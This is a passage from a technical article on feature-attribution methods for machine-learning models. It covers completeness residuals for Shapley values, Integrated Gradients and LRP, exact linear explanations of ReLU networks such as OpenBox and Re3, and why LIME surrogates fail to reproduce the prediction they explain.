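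DeepLIFT avoids the problem with biases because it works with differences between the explained point and the reference, and a bias is the same at both, so it cancels. In the running example, its standard rule gives (2/3, 7/3), the same as Integrated Gradients. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is no longer exact in networks that multiply units together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂), whose output at (2, 1) is 1. With a baseline of zeros, if DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the product, it assigns 1 to each feature, for a total of 2.

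### Which methods pass

Sarpong and Commey bring these methods into one taxonomy in their survey of July 2026. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they describe each method by five choices:

- the value function, which specifies the output when some features are absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the reference to the explained point
- the distribution of perturbations
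- the rule for conserving a quantity as it moves through the network

Shapley methods depend mainly on the value function, Integrated Gradients on the reference and the path, LIME and occlusion on the perturbations, and LRP and DeepLIFT on the conservation rule. Sarpong and Commey then tabulate which axioms each method satisfies. They list exact Shapley values, Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP as satisfying completeness. The plain gradient and occlusion do not satisfy it. Gradient × input and LIME do so only under certain conditions, and a fitted intercept complicates the result for LIME.

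Most of these verdicts can be checked by hand on the running example, with the constant term set to the baseline output of 0.

| Method | Attribution | Total | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2/3, 7/3) | 3 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | (2/3, 7/3) | 3 | 0 |
| LRP, bias share not redistributed | (2, 3) | 5 | −2 |
| Gradient × input | (2, 3) | 5 | −2 |
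| Removal of single features | (3, 3) | 6 | −3 |

Removing either feature lowers the output by the full 3, so the last method counts the same output twice. LRP and gradient × input agree because LRP with the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient × input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, as Ancona and colleagues prove.

Two entries in Sarpong and Commey's table need correcting. The table lists LRP as complete without qualification, but LRP is not always complete in a network with biases. It also lists gradient × input as complete only for linear models, when the method is also complete for ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, and for any function that scales in this way, the products of gradient and input add up to the output. If we delete the −1 from the running example, the output at (2, 1) becomes 5, which is the sum of the attributions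 (2, 3).

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy is more useful for explaining why two exact methods disagree. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline here but different paths. Integrated Gradients changes both features together along a straight line, whereas a Shapley value averages over paths that change one feature at a time. The gap between 1.5 and 2/3 comes from this difference in paths.

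In Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee give infinite weight to the mask that keeps every feature and the mask that keeps none, so the fitted formula must match the model at both. In practice, the software imposes these two matches as constraints and fits the formula to the other sampled masks. Kernel SHAP therefore passes with a residual of zero however few masks it samples, even if its estimates of the Shapley values are poor.

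### Fixing the constant term beforehand

Without a rule for the constant term, any attribution can pass the test. In the running example, the absurd attribution (100, −50) adds up to 50, and a constant term of −47 brings the total to the model's output of 3. Setting φ₀ = f(x) − Σφᵢ makes any attribution of any prediction match the output.

The test is meaningful only if the constant comes from a rule that doesn't use the shortfall. The constant can be, for instance, the output at the baseline or the average output over a background set. With the constant fixed at 0, the absurd attribution has a residual of −47 and fails. Rescaling the contributions until they fit is no better than adjusting the constant. For example, multiplying the gradient × input attribution (2, 3) by 3/5 gives (1.2, 1.8), which adds up to 3 but only hides the missing bias.

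The constant is easy to get wrong, and Lundberg and Lee's own paper contains such an error. For a linear model f(x) = Σwⱼxⱼ + b with independent features, it gives the contributions as wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) and the constant as b. These contributions are measured relative to the average input, so the constant has to be the average output, b + ΣwⱼE[xⱼ]. Suppose f(x) = 2x + 1, x averages 5, and the explained point is x = 3. The output is 7 and the contribution is −4. Adding the average output of 11 to the contribution gives the correct total of 7, but adding b = 1 gives −3.

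### How exactness gets lost in practice

A method that is exact in theory can still produce attributions that do not sum to the correct total. With Integrated Gradients, the usual cause is too few integration steps. Sundararajan and colleagues use evenly spaced points that end at the point being explained, which gives the following results for the running example.

| Steps | Attribution | Total | Residual |
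|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | 5 | −2 |
| 5 | (1.2, 2.6) | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| 10 | (0.8, 2.4) | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 20 | (0.8, 2.4) | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 50 | (0.72, 2.36) | 3.08 | −0.08 |
| 100 | (0.68, 2.34) | 3.02 | −0.02 |

A single step is the same as gradient × input. Going from 10 steps to 20 does not reduce the error, because it depends on where the points fall around the kink at α = 1/3. Sundararajan and colleagues usually need 20 to 300 steps to bring the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to check the sum of the attributions and add steps if it is off.

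Attributions can add up to the correct total and still be wrong, because errors in different features can cancel. For ReLU(x₁ − 1/3) − ReLU(x₂ − 1/3) at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the exact attribution is (2/3, −2/3), but a single step gives (1, −1). Both add up to the correct total of 0. It is safer to compare the attributions themselves with those from a larger number of steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier, comparing attributions computed with 1 to 256 steps against a 300-step reference. It found 128 steps sufficient.

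Another common cause is explaining one output and reporting another. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applies LRP after removing any final softmax layer, the step that turns logits into probabilities. The relevances then split the logit among the inputs, so a reader has to convert their total to a probability before comparing it with the predicted probability, as with SHAP's log-odds. Converting each contribution separately does not work. In the running example, it would turn each Shapley value of 1.5 into 0.82, and the sum of these numbers would be meaningless. With more than two classes, converting the total also requires the logits of the other classes.

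Regression models have a similar problem with units. Islam and colleagues, who study predictions of flight take-off delays, warn that normalising or standardising can easily break the match with the original scale. Standardised targets are simple to convert back. Suppose that delays average 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 15, and that the model predicts 0.8 standard deviations above the average, or 32 minutes. If the contributions are 0.5 and 0.2 and the constant term is 0.1, multiplying the contributions by 15 gives 7.5 and 3 minutes. Multiplying the constant by 15 and adding the average gives 21.5 minutes, so the total is 32. This works because standardising is a linear operation. If the model predicts the logarithm of the delay, contributions that add up on the log scale become factors that multiply, and they can't be converted separately into minutes that add up to the prediction.

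Even when an attribution is exact, its display may not be. A chart of the five largest contributions omits the rest, which may be small individually but large together. An extra bar for all other features combined solves this. Such group totals can be useful, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' study of a molecule. Pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%, so the features of the individual atoms must account for the remaining 57%. Heatmaps often lose the total. Bach and colleagues, for example, divide some of theirs by the largest absolute value so that the colours run from −1 to 1. Checking the sum then requires the numbers from before that step.

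SHAP users have to estimate the model's average output from a background set, which can also cause errors. If they use the same set to compute both the contributions and the constant term, the sum matches the model's output exactly, even when the set is small and unrepresentative. But if they compute the contributions from 200 background examples and the constant from the whole training set, the residual equals the difference between the two averages.

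Replacing the average output with the output at the average input causes a similar error. Lundberg and Lee use this replacement as an approximation that assumes the model is linear. In the running example, a background set of (0, 0) and (2, 2) gives outputs of 0 and 6, which average 3, but the output at the average input (1, 1) is 2. Contributions measured from (1, 1) add up to 3 − 2 = 1, so adding them to a constant of 3 gives 4 instead of the model's output of 3.

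Shapley values estimated from randomly chosen orderings can also have the wrong total if each feature gets its own sample of orderings, as in an older sampling method that Lundberg and Lee describe. In the running example, applying a single ordering to both features gives (0, 3) or (3, 0), which always adds up to 3. With a separate ordering for each feature, the result can also be (0, 0) or (3, 3). Larger samples reduce the error in the total, and using the same orderings for every feature eliminates it.

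### Computing and reporting a residual

The residual is the model's output minus the constant term and all the contributions, calculated from unrounded numbers. The output must be the same one that the attribution method explained, and it must come from running the model on the explained point with the same preprocessing as the method. The report should give the constant term and the rule that produced it. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies covers much of what else to report: the output being explained, the baseline, any transformation applied for display, and the number of steps or samples.

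The absolute residual is easy to interpret because it is in the model's own units. For a relative residual, the best denominator is usually |f(x) − φ₀|, the amount that the method had to distribute among the features. Dividing by the output itself can make a bad explanation look good. Suppose a model predicts a house price of $505,000, the constant term is $500,000, and the residual is $2,500. The residual is only 0.5% of the output, but it is half of the $5,000 that the method had to distribute.

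The relative residual becomes unstable when the output is close to the constant term. A study of many predictions can avoid this by dividing the sum of the absolute residuals by the sum of the absolute amounts to be explained. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which replaces the straight line with a path based on causal relations between features, reports a pooled relative error of this kind, with its mean and standard deviation over several random seeds. It also plots the absolute residual for each of 500 samples on a problem with 774 features, which can show a few large errors that an average would hide. Averaging signed residuals can hide even more, because positive and negative ones cancel.

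A reasonable tolerance depends on why the residual exists. Exact Shapley values and Kernel SHAP should leave only rounding error, and one part in 100,000 is a generous allowance in single-precision arithmetic. Anything much larger points to a mistake, such as a mismatched output or background set, which the user should find before reading the attribution. With Integrated Gradients some error is unavoidable, and Sundararajan and colleagues' 5% is good enough for a heatmap. For people who use the individual numbers, the residual should be well below the smallest contribution they intend to interpret. If a credit model's factors contribute 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05 to the log-odds of default, a residual of 0.04 is only about 6% of the total, but it is nearly as large as the third factor's contribution.

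## Exact explanations read from a ReLU network

A ReLU network allows an additive explanation with no residual beyond rounding error, because the network computes a linear formula around almost any input. Anyone who has the weights can work out that formula and read the contributions from it.

### Collapsing the layers

A ReLU unit with input z outputs s·z, where the switch s is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. Let S₁ and S₂ be diagonal matrices that hold the switches of the two hidden layers. The network then computes

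h₁ = S₁(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = S₂(W₂h₁ + b₂)
f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃

Substituting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives

f(x) = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ x + (W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃)

The matrix in front of x is A, and the term in brackets is D, so f(x) = Ax + D. Each additional layer adds another set of switches and another multiplication.

The network as a whole is not linear, because the switches depend on x. But all inputs with the same pattern of switches share the same A and D and form a linear region. Within a region, each switch imposes a linear inequality on x, so the region is convex and has flat sides.

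The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has two units and four regions.

| Active units | Region | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

At the explained point (2, 1), the units receive 2 and 1, so both are active and the first formula applies. The contributions are 1·2 = 2 for x₁ and 3·1 = 3 for x₂. These contributions and the constant term of −2 add up to the output of 3.

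The contributions match those of gradient × input, because A is the network's gradient inside the region. D is the biases' share of the output. Since D always equals f(x) − Ax, the sum at the explained point is correct unless someone has miscalculated. The formula is informative because the same A and D also give the network's output everywhere else in the region. At (3, 1), for example, both the formula and the network give 4.

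### From OpenBox to Re3

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived this formula for a single input and built a method called OpenBox on it. OpenBox finds the pattern of active units for each training example and stores a formula for each new pattern. One of their networks had 22 hidden units, which allow about 4.2 million patterns, but its 20,000 training points produced only 266.

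Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each of two tasks, telling ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. OpenBox's predicted probabilities matched the network's on every image, while LIME's did not and sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. They then set each method's top-weighted pixels to zero and ran the network again. On average, removing OpenBox's pixels changed the probability more than removing LIME's. This second result is better evidence of faithfulness because it involves inputs other than the one being explained.

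Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), the method of Barua and colleagues, computes only the region that contains the explained point. They present this as an advance over OpenBox, which they wrongly describe as enumerating all regions. OpenBox's formula for one input needs no other region, and its algorithm visits only regions that contain training data. Re3 mainly adds analysis around the formula, reporting which units are active, how each feature's signal passes through them, and how far the input can move before the formula changes. It makes no random draws, and it returned identical explanations in a 50-run comparison.

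The Re3 paper says that the method replicates individual predictions without error. It supports this with the algebra above and with the finding that Re3's classification accuracy matches the network's. Matching accuracy is weak support, because two models can classify the same share of inputs correctly and still produce different outputs. The algebra is enough to show that the formula is exact, but testing the software would require the residuals, which are the differences between Re3's outputs and the network's.

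### How many regions the data reach

Barua and colleagues trained three networks on each of five datasets. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 units, two layers of 8 and 4, or three layers of 16, 8 and 4. All of them classified more than 80% of the test examples correctly. The table gives the number of regions that contained training examples.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
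|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 210 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion sensors | 31,991 | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 253,680 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

The networks may have many more regions that no training example reached. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that counting all of a network's regions is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. It also notes that researchers use several definitions of a linear region that are not equivalent. Re3 counts patterns of active units.

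The counts show how widely one formula applies. In the one-layer diabetes network, a single region held two thirds of the test examples, so its formula nearly summarizes the whole model. The three-layer spam network averaged fewer than two training messages per region. Its test messages fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training messages. An exact formula for one message in such a network may not apply to any other message in the dataset.

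Image data is split into regions even more finely. In networks that read the raw pixels of handwritten digits, Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. They reduced the number by first passing the images through convolutional layers, which extract 128 learned features, and applying Re3 only to the layers after that. But the contributions then belong to those features, which have no obvious meaning, rather than to pixels. The formula can still be applied all the way back to the pixels because convolution and pooling are also linear for a given input, as Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) note in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*.

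### How far the formula reaches

Re3 offers "what-if" analysis, which lets a user change a feature in the formula and read off the new output. The answer is exact as long as the new input stays in the same region. If a first-layer unit receives w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary where the unit switches on or off is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. In the running example, the two distances are 2/√2 ≈ 1.414 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, so the formula holds for any change shorter than 0.707.

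For larger changes, the direction matters. The table applies the formula x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 to the masked inputs.

| Input | Distance from (2, 1) | Formula | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 2.24 | −2 | 0 |

The formula correctly predicts the effect of removing x₂, because both units stay active, but it predicts that removing x₁ will lower the output by 2, when the actual drop is 3. To check a particular change, a user can run the network on the new input and compare which units are active. If the same units are active, the formula holds for the new input and for every input on the straight line between the two points, because the region is convex.

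Barua and colleagues measured boundary distances for the Iris test flowers, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The median was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. They calculated that a change of 0.5 would leave 26.7% of the flowers in their regions with one hidden layer, 23.3% with two and 6.7% with three.

The figures for two and three layers are unreliable, however, because Re3 divides each unit's input by the size of that unit's own incoming weights. This gives a distance between inputs in the first layer, but in later layers it gives a distance between outputs of the layer below, which may be much larger or smaller. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the correct calculation. It first collapses the network up to the unit, so that the unit's input becomes v·x + a, and then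 divides that input by the size of v.

For example, suppose a network has one feature, x. Its first unit computes h = ReLU(10x), and its second receives h − 5. At x = 1, the second unit receives 5 and its weight on h is 1, so Re3's rule gives a distance of 5. But the unit switches off at x = 0.5, which is only 0.5 away. The first unit switches at x = 0, so Re3's rule would give 1 as the distance to the nearest boundary, twice the true value. If the first layer shrinks its inputs instead of magnifying them, the calculated distance can be too small. The figures for one-layer networks are correct, but those for deeper networks are not safe ranges for changing the features.

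Larger networks probably have smaller regions. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) cites a result that the expected distance to the nearest boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units. On that basis, if a network had a thousand times as many units, the expected distance would be about a thousandth as long, and an exact formula would cover very little besides the explained point.

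Training can change this to some extent. The Re3 paper tested two standard penalties on weights and activations, which reduced the number of regions in some networks and increased it in others. It suggests designing a penalty for the purpose. Croce and colleagues had already used one that applies when training points lie close to a region boundary. It enlarged the regions considerably, although their aim was to make classifiers robust to small input changes, not to explain them.

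### Agreement with LIME and SHAP

Barua and colleagues also compared Re3 with LIME and SHAP by averaging each method's contributions over the test set and ranking the features. The rank correlation with LIME ranged from 0.48, for the three-layer spam network, to 1.00, and the correlation with SHAP ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. They describe the agreement on Iris as perfect at every depth, but their table gives 0.80 for LIME with two hidden layers. Iris has four features, so this means two features next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

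These rankings are for whole datasets, and they can agree even if explanations of individual predictions do not. The Re3 paper takes agreement with LIME and SHAP as a sign that its method finds the important features, after criticising both for being approximate and unstable. If the formula is exact, agreement with an approximation adds little support. The lower correlation on spam does not show that any method has failed, since the three methods measure different things.

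### Probabilities are not exact in the same way

The formula Ax + D gives logits. Barua and colleagues also report what they call exact probability contributions. As they describe Algorithm 3, it takes the contributions to the logits and applies the derivative of the softmax function to them. For class c, this gives feature i

p_c × [ c's logit contribution from i − Σ over k of (p_k × k's logit contribution from i) ]

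where p_k is the probability of class k. Suppose a two-class model has logits (3, 0), with the running example supplying the first logit. The probability of the first class is 0.953, and the derivative p(1 − p) is 0.045. The contributions of 2 and 3 become 0.090 and 0.136, and the constant of −2 becomes −0.090. Their total is 0.136, which is neither the probability of 0.953 nor the increase of 0.453 from the baseline probability of 0.5.

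These numbers are correct as slopes, but they are not shares of the probability. They measure how the probability responds to a small proportional change in each feature, and they shrink as the model becomes more certain. With logits of (10, 0), they would total about 0.0005, although the probability is almost 1. If the dataset rankings average these probability contributions, as the article's discussion suggests, uncertain predictions affect the rankings much more than confident ones. The derivative is 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely, over five times its value at a logit of 3.

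Chu and colleagues avoid the problem by applying softmax only to the total, so the prediction is softmax(Ax + D). Subtracting one class's formula from another's gives a linear formula for the log-odds between the two classes, which can be divided exactly among the features. Subtraction also removes an ambiguity in the separate logits, because adding the same amount to every class's logit changes the contributions but none of the probabilities.

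### What the constant hides

The constant D is the value that the formula would give at zero if the region extended that far. It usually differs from the output when no feature is present. In the running example, D is −2, while the output at the baseline (0, 0) is 0.

The features also affect D, because they determine which units are active and therefore which biases contribute to it. D is 0 at (0, 0), where neither unit is active, and −2 at (2, 1), where both are. An explanation that doesn't assign the −2 to any feature is correct within the region where both units are active, but it omits the fact that the features determine whether the input is in that region.

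How the output is divided between D and the features depends on where each feature's scale starts. Suppose the first feature is measured from 2 instead of 0, as u = x₁ − 2. The formula becomes u + 3x₂, and u is 0 at the explained point, so the contributions are now 0 and 3, with a constant of 0. Both versions are exact and the network's behaviour is the same, but the first feature's contribution has changed from 2 to 0. Re3's experiments used standardised features, so its contributions are measured from the average training example.

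Contributions inside the network can also cancel. Lim and colleagues give an example in which the output at (1, 4) is 3 and a positive output means the positive class. One unit adds −x₁ + x₂ to the output, another adds −x₁ − x₂ + 4, and later biases add 1. These sum to the exact formula −2x₁ + 5, in which x₁ contributes −2 and x₂ contributes 0, so all the support for the positive class comes from the constant. A small change in x₂ would have no effect, but the formula does not show that the two units use x₂ in opposite ways.

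Their solution is to explain the prediction with only some of the active units. The first unit alone gives −x₁ + x₂ + 1, in which x₂ supports the positive class. But this formula gives 4 at the explained point, while the network outputs 3, so the explanation is no longer exact.

### Smooth activations and language models

Many current networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Barua and colleagues note that such functions have no clear boundary between on and off, so a network that uses them does not break into exact linear pieces. A linear formula can still reproduce the network's output at one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs such formulas for language models with up to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

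The method treats part of each nonlinear operation as a fixed number. For example, the activation function Swish is x·sigmoid(x), and Golden keeps the first factor as a variable but freezes the second at its value for the current input. Golden also freezes the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, and the scaling factors in normalisation layers. The remaining computation is linear, and because the layers have no biases, there is no constant D. Multiplying each input token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

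But Golden says the match holds only at the input itself. For a single Swish unit at x = 1, sigmoid(x) is 0.731, so the frozen formula is 0.731x, which gives the correct output of 0.731. The true slope there is 0.928, so the frozen formula underestimates the effect of small changes by about a fifth. The ordinary gradient predicts small changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input gives 0.928 instead of 0.731. In a ReLU network, the same coefficients reproduce the output and predict small changes, whereas in a smooth network a user generally has to choose between the two unless the formula includes a constant to make up the difference.

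The result also depends on what the user freezes, because some layers in these models multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, which assigns the whole 6 to x₂, while freezing x₂ gives 3x₁, which assigns it all to x₁. Both formulas reproduce the output exactly, so the user can't choose between them on that basis.

### Networks that produce their own coefficients

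Another approach is to build the linear formula into the model. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, whose predictions have the form

y = a + Σ π_d(x)·z_d

An encoder turns the input x into internal features, and a decoder turns those into one coefficient π_d(x) for each feature z_d that the user can understand, such as a pixel. The last step multiplies each coefficient by its feature and adds up the results to produce the prediction. Because the explanation uses this same formula, it reproduces every prediction, whatever activation functions the network uses. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such explanations aligned.

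We learn little about the features from this form alone, because the coefficients can be any function of the input. In the running example, we can use the coefficients f(x)/x₁ for x₁ and 0 for x₂ whenever x₁ is not zero. At (2, 1), these assign the whole output of 3 to x₁. If we instead use 0 for x₁ and f(x)/x₂ for x₂, the whole output is assigned to x₂. Each choice of coefficients is aligned with its own calculation, and both calculations return the same outputs.

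Lobet and Chiaromonte found a similar problem in trained networks. They trained PiNets to detect whether generated images of squares, circles and triangles contained at least one triangle. A version with an unsuitable decoder predicted accurately, but its maps of important pixels looked random. They attribute this to the encoder having already computed the answer, which the decoder then passed on to the last step. The random appearance shows only that the maps were implausible. But when they multiplied the images by these maps and fed the results back to the networks, accuracy fell sharply. This is evidence that the highlighted pixels were not sufficient for the prediction, although the filtered images may also have been unlike anything in the training data.

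A decoder that mirrored the encoder's structure produced maps that picked out the triangles, even though the training labels only indicated whether a triangle was present. More informative targets may also help. In a second experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to predict the total area of water in satellite images. It identified 80% of the water pixels, compared with 90% for a network trained on pixel-by-pixel labels. Predicting an area constrains the coefficients more than predicting whether something is present, since the pixels' scores for water have to add up to the correct area.

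## Why a fitted local surrogate can miss the explained point

The exact formulas in the previous section require either access to a network's weights or a network built for the purpose. LIME needs only the model's outputs, but its surrogate usually gives a different output from the model's at the explained point. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) ran LIME on 160 neural network predictions, and the surrogate's output differed from the network's every time.

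### How LIME fits the surrogate

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps for images, with the software's default settings:

1. Split the image into patches of similar colour, typically 60 to 100 of them.
2. Make 1,000 altered images. Each patch has an even chance of being kept, and the patch's average colour replaces it if it is not.
3. Run the model on every altered image.
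4. Give each image a weight that falls as the number of missing patches rises.
5. Fit a linear function of the masks by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

Apart from the small penalty, the last step chooses the constant and the contributions that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered images, π(z) is the weight, f(z) is the model's output and g(z) is the surrogate's prediction.

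The sample also includes the original image. TensorWatch's copy of LIME's function *explain_instance_with_data()* treats the first image in the sample as the original. The original has the largest possible weight, 1, but nearly all the other 999 images have about half their patches missing, and at the default kernel width each of those still has a weight of about 0.5. The original therefore has only about 0.2% of the total weight, and the regression will miss it if that allows a better fit to the other images.

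Leaving the penalty aside, least squares guarantees that the weighted errors add up to zero over the whole sample, and also over the images that keep any given patch. But positive and negative errors can cancel without any single error being zero. The surrogate is guaranteed to pass through every sample only if the model's outputs on the masks are additive.

### Fitting the running example

In the running example, the model outputs 3 when both features are present and 0 on the other three masked inputs. No additive formula matches all four outputs. The table shows where the error falls for different fits.

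| Fit | Contributions | Constant term | Prediction at (2, 1) | Sum of squared errors on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.5, 1.5) | −0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Explained point weighted nine times | (1.93, 1.93) | −0.96 | 2.893 | 2.80 |
| Forced through the explained point | (2, 2) | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Forced through the explained point and the baseline | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

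With equal weights, the contribution of x₁ is the average output when x₁ is present (1.5) minus the average when it is absent (0), and the same is true of x₂. The surrogate must also match the overall average output of 0.75, so its constant is −0.75 and its prediction at the explained point is 2.25. The residual of 0.75 is not sampling error, because the fit uses every possible mask.

Giving the explained point extra weight reduces the residual there but never removes it. If that point has weight w and each of the others has weight 1, the residual is 3/(3w + 1), which is 0.107 at w = 9 and about 0.01 at w = 99. The residual is zero only if the surrogate is constrained to match the model at that point, and the contributions are then (2, 2).

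The last row shows Kernel SHAP's fit. Its contributions are the Shapley values, and the fit with equal weights gives the same contributions but a different constant. The contributions match because the model has only two features. With more features, the fit with equal weights averages a feature's effect over all masks, whereas the Shapley value averages it over all orderings, and these averages generally differ.

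LIME's cap on the number of features can increase the surrogate's error at the explained point. If the surrogate may use only one feature, the best fit with equal weights gives that feature a contribution of 1.5 and sets the constant to 0, so it predicts 1.5 instead of 3.

### Linear models in tables and in images

One might expect a linear surrogate to reproduce a linear model exactly. Whether it does depends on how LIME encodes the features.

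For tabular data, LIME by default divides each feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a range at random for each feature and draws a value from that range. The surrogate is given only a binary input for each feature, which is 1 if the drawn value is in the same range as the explained point's value and 0 otherwise.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what this procedure returns for a linear model. As the sample grows, the surrogate's prediction at the explained point settles near

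f(μ̃) − Σ aⱼθⱼ/αⱼ

where aⱼ is the model's coefficient for feature j, μ̃ is the weighted average of the samples, αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the explained point's range, and θⱼ depends on where that range lies. The formula looks opaque, but the subtraction simply moves each feature from its overall average to its average within the range. The surrogate therefore predicts the model's output at the average point of the explained point's ranges, not at the explained point itself.

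For example, suppose f(x) = 10x and x has a standard normal distribution. The third quarter of the data runs from 0 to 0.67, and its mean is about 0.32. At x = 0.1 the model outputs 1, but the surrogate predicts about 3.2. More samples make the surrogate's prediction more stable but don't correct the error. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect, and the errors at the explained point clustered around a nonzero value.

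The ranges also distort the contributions. Each contribution is the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average value inside the range and its average value outside. In the same example, the contributions were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the coefficients are equal in size. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the inside and outside averages of x₂ became equal and its contribution became zero, so a user would conclude that the model ignores x₂.

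The proof assumes normally distributed samples, no penalty, and weights based on the distance between the actual values. LIME's default weights depend only on which ranges match. This difference changes how the procedure averages within a range, but the surrogate still gives every point in a range the same prediction.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found the opposite. With a linear model and a large sample, the constant is the model's output when every patch is replaced, and each patch's contribution is the change in output from restoring it. These add up to exactly f(x), whatever the kernel width. This is because, in an image, a 1 always stands for the same patch and a 0 for the same replacement, so a linear model is additive in the masks. The surrogate can therefore match every sample, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off. Tabular LIME can also match a linear model if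 the user turns off the ranges and fits the surrogate to the actual values.

The result for images does not extend to nonlinear models. Garreau and Mardaoui also study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies across p patches and the kernel is wide, each patch gets a contribution of about 1/2^(p−1). Adding these contributions to the surrogate's intercept gives a prediction of (p + 1)/2ᵖ at the explained point, where the detector outputs 1.

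| Patches the shape covers | Contribution of each | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |

The running example is the second row multiplied by 3. LIME picks out the right patches in every row, so Garreau and Mardaoui regard the result as reassuring. But the numbers fall further below the output as the shape spreads over more patches.

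Another of their experiments suggests how far large networks are from the linear case. For a linear model, LIME's contributions equal Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five patches from the two methods by dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier. Chance would give about 0.05.

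### Fitting the neighbourhood and fitting the point

Neighbourhood fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model on inputs around the explained point. Researchers usually measure it with R² or root mean square error. Both average over many inputs, so the surrogate's error at the explained point hardly affects them.

A surrogate can therefore have high neighbourhood fidelity and still have a large residual at the explained point. Suppose a model has ten features, adds 1 to its output for each one present, and adds a bonus of 5 if all ten are present. A linear fit with equal weights on all 1,024 masks has an R² of 0.99. At the explained point, where all ten features are present, the fit predicts 10.05 and the model outputs 15. R² is high despite this error because the bonus affects only one of the 1,024 masks, the one being explained.

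It is even easier for a surrogate to match the explained point exactly but fit poorly overall. In the running example, a constant surrogate of 3, with contributions of (0, 0), has no residual at the explained point. But it is wrong by 3 on each of the other masked inputs, so its R² is −3, whereas a constant equal to the average output would get 0.

When LIME's surrogate and the original model give different predictions for the explained point, the usual advice is to concentrate the fit on nearby samples. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes a version of LIME, suggests a smaller kernel width, but warns that the predictions can still differ if the point is an outlier or lies near a decision boundary. A small width can also leave the explanation empty. In *S-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions on a wine dataset, and at a width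 of 0.1 it gave every feature a contribution of zero.

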